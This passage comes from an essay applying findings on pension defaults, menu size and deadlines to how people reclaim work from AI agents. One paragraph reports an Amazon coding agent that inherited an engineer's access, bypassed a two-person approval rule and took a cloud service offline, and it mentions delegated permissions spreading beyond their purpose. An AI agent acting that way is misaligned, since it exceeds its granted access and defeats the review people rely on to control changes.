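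The 2,238 employees who had held the removed funds ended up in cheaper ones. Keim and Mitchell estimate that this could save each of them more than $9,400 over 20 years, assuming the lower costs last and the savings earn 5% a year. However, these employees were already saving, so the study can't show whether a shorter menu gets people to start saving.

Keim and Mitchell also cite a more relevant study. When Oregon's university system expanded its menu from 10 funds to 19, the share of employees who ended up in the default fund rose from 21% to 34%. Procrastination would produce this pattern, but so would choice overload.

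### An easier full return

Making the full return easier takes nothing away from the people who want it. But in the menu model, modest help isn't enough. If a colleague's notes cut the effort from 10 units to 6, the naive analyst would still put off the full return.

Some employers made joining a pension plan easier by choosing a contribution rate and investments in advance, so employees only had to say yes or no. *Simplification and Saving* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2006) found that this raised enrolment by 10 to 20 percentage points. *Reducing the Complexity Costs of 401(k) Participation Through Quick Enrollment* (Laibson, Choi and Madrian, 2009) found that, at one company, it tripled participation among new employees three months after they started.

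An agent could offer a similar package, with the training days, files and sections of the report already chosen. The pension studies show that removing the effort of deciding helps, but most of the analyst's effort comes after she decides. An employee who accepts a pension plan has nothing left to do, while she still has two days of relearning. The package would help her more if it included good notes on the database, which the agent might be able to write.

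Regular practice could also keep the work from becoming so hard to take back in full. Herrmann argues that people learn from interventions if they can use them to experiment. For example, a plant operator whose AI warns about a pump might keep the pump running, with a spare ready, to see whether the AI was right. An analyst who wrote one report a month herself would have less to relearn if she later wanted the whole job back.

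### The small return first

A designer could also keep the full return but unlock it only after the limited one. The naive analyst would then no longer see the limited return as a stopgap for a single week, because she couldn't reach the full one without it. Doing the limited return this Monday and the full one next Monday is worth 129.0 to her, and starting a week later is worth 128.3, so she starts this Monday.

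She will probably stop there, as she does after pausing the agent, but half the benefit is much better than none. Stopping partway is worse if the early step brings no benefit by itself. Kleinberg and Oren describe a project with steps of 1 and 4 units of effort and a reward of 7 at the end. With a β of ½, a naive person does the first step because the whole project feels like 3 units of effort for a reward of 3.5. Then the second step feels like 4 units, more than the reward seems worth, and she gives up with nothing.

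Splitting a task well into steps avoids some of this waste. Suppose people's values of β are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a task takes half as much effort as it is worth. By Kleinberg and Oren's formula, 50% of them finish the task as a single job, 71% finish if the designer splits it well into two steps, and 84% finish if it is split well into four. Anyone who does the first step also does the rest. But people in this model can only continue or quit, while the analyst can also put a step off until next week.

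Unlocking the returns in order burdens other people relatively little. Someone ready for the full return can still have it after 2 more units of effort and a week's delay.

### A date on which the work comes back

A designer could also set an end date for the agent's job, so that the report would go back to the analyst on 30 June unless she renewed the agent.

Evidence from pension plans suggests that such defaults can be very powerful. In 2001, Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea reported that 86% of new employees participated when their employer enrolled them automatically, compared with 37% of earlier hires who had to sign up. *Optimal Defaults and Active Decisions* (2009), by Carroll, Choi and colleagues, cites this and similar studies in which automatic enrolment raised participation by more than 50 percentage points. About three-quarters of participants at first kept the contribution rate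 and investments their employer had chosen. Simplified enrolment had a much smaller effect, according to the NBER summary *Simplification Raises Saving Rates*.

However, automatic enrolment works by doing the employee's task for her. The money leaves her pay unless she acts to stop it. When the agent's job ends, nobody has relearned the database and the analyst has a report due that Monday, so renewing the agent is easier than taking the work back.

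In the model, suppose the agent's job ends every Monday unless the analyst renews it for another week. Putting off the full return for a week seems to gain her about 1.7 units, so she renews whenever renewing takes less effort than that. If renewing takes one click, the effort is far less, so she renews every week and never takes the report back.

A default date would work better if the charity also arranged some of the preparation. It could book a trainer for the last week of June and clear two days in her calendar, so that she would have to cancel to delay. It could also give her back only the commentary, which she can manage with little preparation.

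A default that returns work to users without preparing them could leave someone with a report they can no longer write. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* cites a long-standing finding about automation that the better a system performs, the less prepared people are to take over from it. So a sudden return may do the most harm to users who have relied on an agent longest.

Letting an agent's permissions expire can still improve safety, even if it does nothing about procrastination. In 44 of the 695 incidents, permissions or decisions delegated for one purpose spread to others, and an expiry date can limit the resulting harm. In one case, an Amazon coding agent inherited an engineer's access, bypassed a rule that two people must approve changes, and took a cloud service offline in mainland China for about 13 hours.

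### Requiring a choice

Carroll and colleagues studied an alternative to defaults, which is to require people to choose. Until November 1997, a large American financial company required new employees to return a form within 30 days stating whether they wanted to join its retirement plan. Only about 5% ignored the form, even though there was no formal penalty for doing so. The company then switched to a telephone system that employees could call whenever they wanted to join.

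After three months, 69% of the employees who had to choose were in the plan, compared with 41% of those who could call at any time. The second group took 30 months to reach 69%. The gap was 17 percentage points after two years and 5 points after three and a half.

Other differences besides having to answer may have affected the gap. Employees who missed the 30 days expected to wait until January for another chance, which may have led some to join early. Carroll and colleagues argue that this can't explain the whole gap, because the gap should then have disappeared within a year. The move from paper to telephone may also have mattered, and they couldn't separate its effect. But the company made the plan more attractive at the same time, for example by allowing loans, which should have narrowed the gap.

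In the menu model, having the naive analyst state her choice wouldn't be enough to change what she does. If she filled in a form every June saying what she wanted, she would tick "full return" and plan to begin next Monday. The employees' form worked differently because they had to fill it in whatever they decided, and ticking "yes" enrolled them. A form for the analyst would have to make her start immediately or lose the chance for a while. She would wait up to two weeks for the full return but not three, so she would start if her next chance was at least three weeks away.

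This would lock people into leaving work with an agent even when they want it back. It would also hurt those with good reasons to wait. Ruth, who was right to wait for her charity to decide about its database, would lose 1 unit if she had to choose in April for the whole year.

Carroll and colleagues conclude that requiring people to choose is best when they procrastinate a lot and need different things. A default is better when most people need the same thing, or when the designer knows better than they do what they need. People probably differ widely in which work they want back from AI, which favours asking them to choose. But someone who can no longer judge the agent's reports may not know whether she should take that work back.

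### Deadlines

Two experiments with students seem to give conflicting results about deadlines. In 1992, Tversky and Shafir reported offering students $5 to fill in and return a long questionnaire. Of the students given five days, 60% returned it, compared with 42% of those given three weeks and 25% of those given no deadline.

Bisin and Hyndman (2020), in *Present-bias, procrastination and deadlines in a field experiment*, paid students $15 for each list of words they alphabetized, up to three lists in two weeks. Students with no other deadlines completed 47.0% of the lists, compared with 40.6% for those with evenly spaced deadlines and 36.8% for those who could set their own. In a version with one list and one week, 57.1% of students who could set a deadline finished, compared with 45.6% of those who couldn't, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

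The results conflict less than they seem to, because even the students in Bisin and Hyndman's experiment who had no extra deadlines had to finish within one or two weeks. The experiment shows that adding earlier deadlines to a final one may not help. It didn't test people with no deadline at all, such as the lowest group in Tversky and Shafir's study or the analyst.

Many of Bisin and Hyndman's students started shortly before the deadline, made mistakes and had no time to correct them. Students who gave up on one list rarely tried the next. An analyst with a deadline of 30 June might likewise open the database on 29 June and find that she has two days' work left and only one day to do it. It would be safer to set a date by which she must start, with a colleague present, than a deadline for finishing.

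We also can't assume that people will set good deadlines for themselves. Up to 62% of the students in a session set an earlier deadline for their first list, which suggests that many foresaw trouble. But students who set deadlines completed fewer of the three lists than those who could have set them but didn't. Daniel, who says every Friday that he will start on Monday, might see no need for a deadline, in which case setting a binding one would help him only if somebody else suggested it.

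An earlier study by Dan Ariely and Klaus Wertenbroch found that students did better with deadlines, especially evenly spaced ones. Bisin and Hyndman reanalysed the data from the study's first experiment and found no statistically significant improvement on the assignments with deadlines, though the students' final grades were significantly higher.

### Who decides what is on the menu

Anyone who shortens a menu gains some power over the people who use it. In Keim and Mitchell's study, a committee at the employer decided which funds to remove. Employees could still buy the removed funds through a separate brokerage account, but only 9% of those affected opened one. They may have been content with the shorter menu, or the fees first announced for these accounts may have put them off.

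A company that sells an agent has a clearer conflict of interest, because it usually earns more when people leave work with the agent. It could remove the option to take all the work back from the people most likely to use it, and truthfully say that shorter menus help procrastinators.

The company could also use the menu result to discourage users from taking work back, by advertising an impressive programme for relearning an entire job, knowing that most users would plan to join but never begin. Those users might otherwise have taken back a few paragraphs of commentary. Nothing in the sources suggests that any company has done this, but it would be hard to detect because offering more ways to take work back looks generous.

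An employer could choose the menu instead, but it may have delegated the work to save money. Publishing how many users start and finish each kind of return would be one safeguard. If thousands of people planned a full return and almost nobody completed one, outsiders could at least ask why it was still at the top of the menu.
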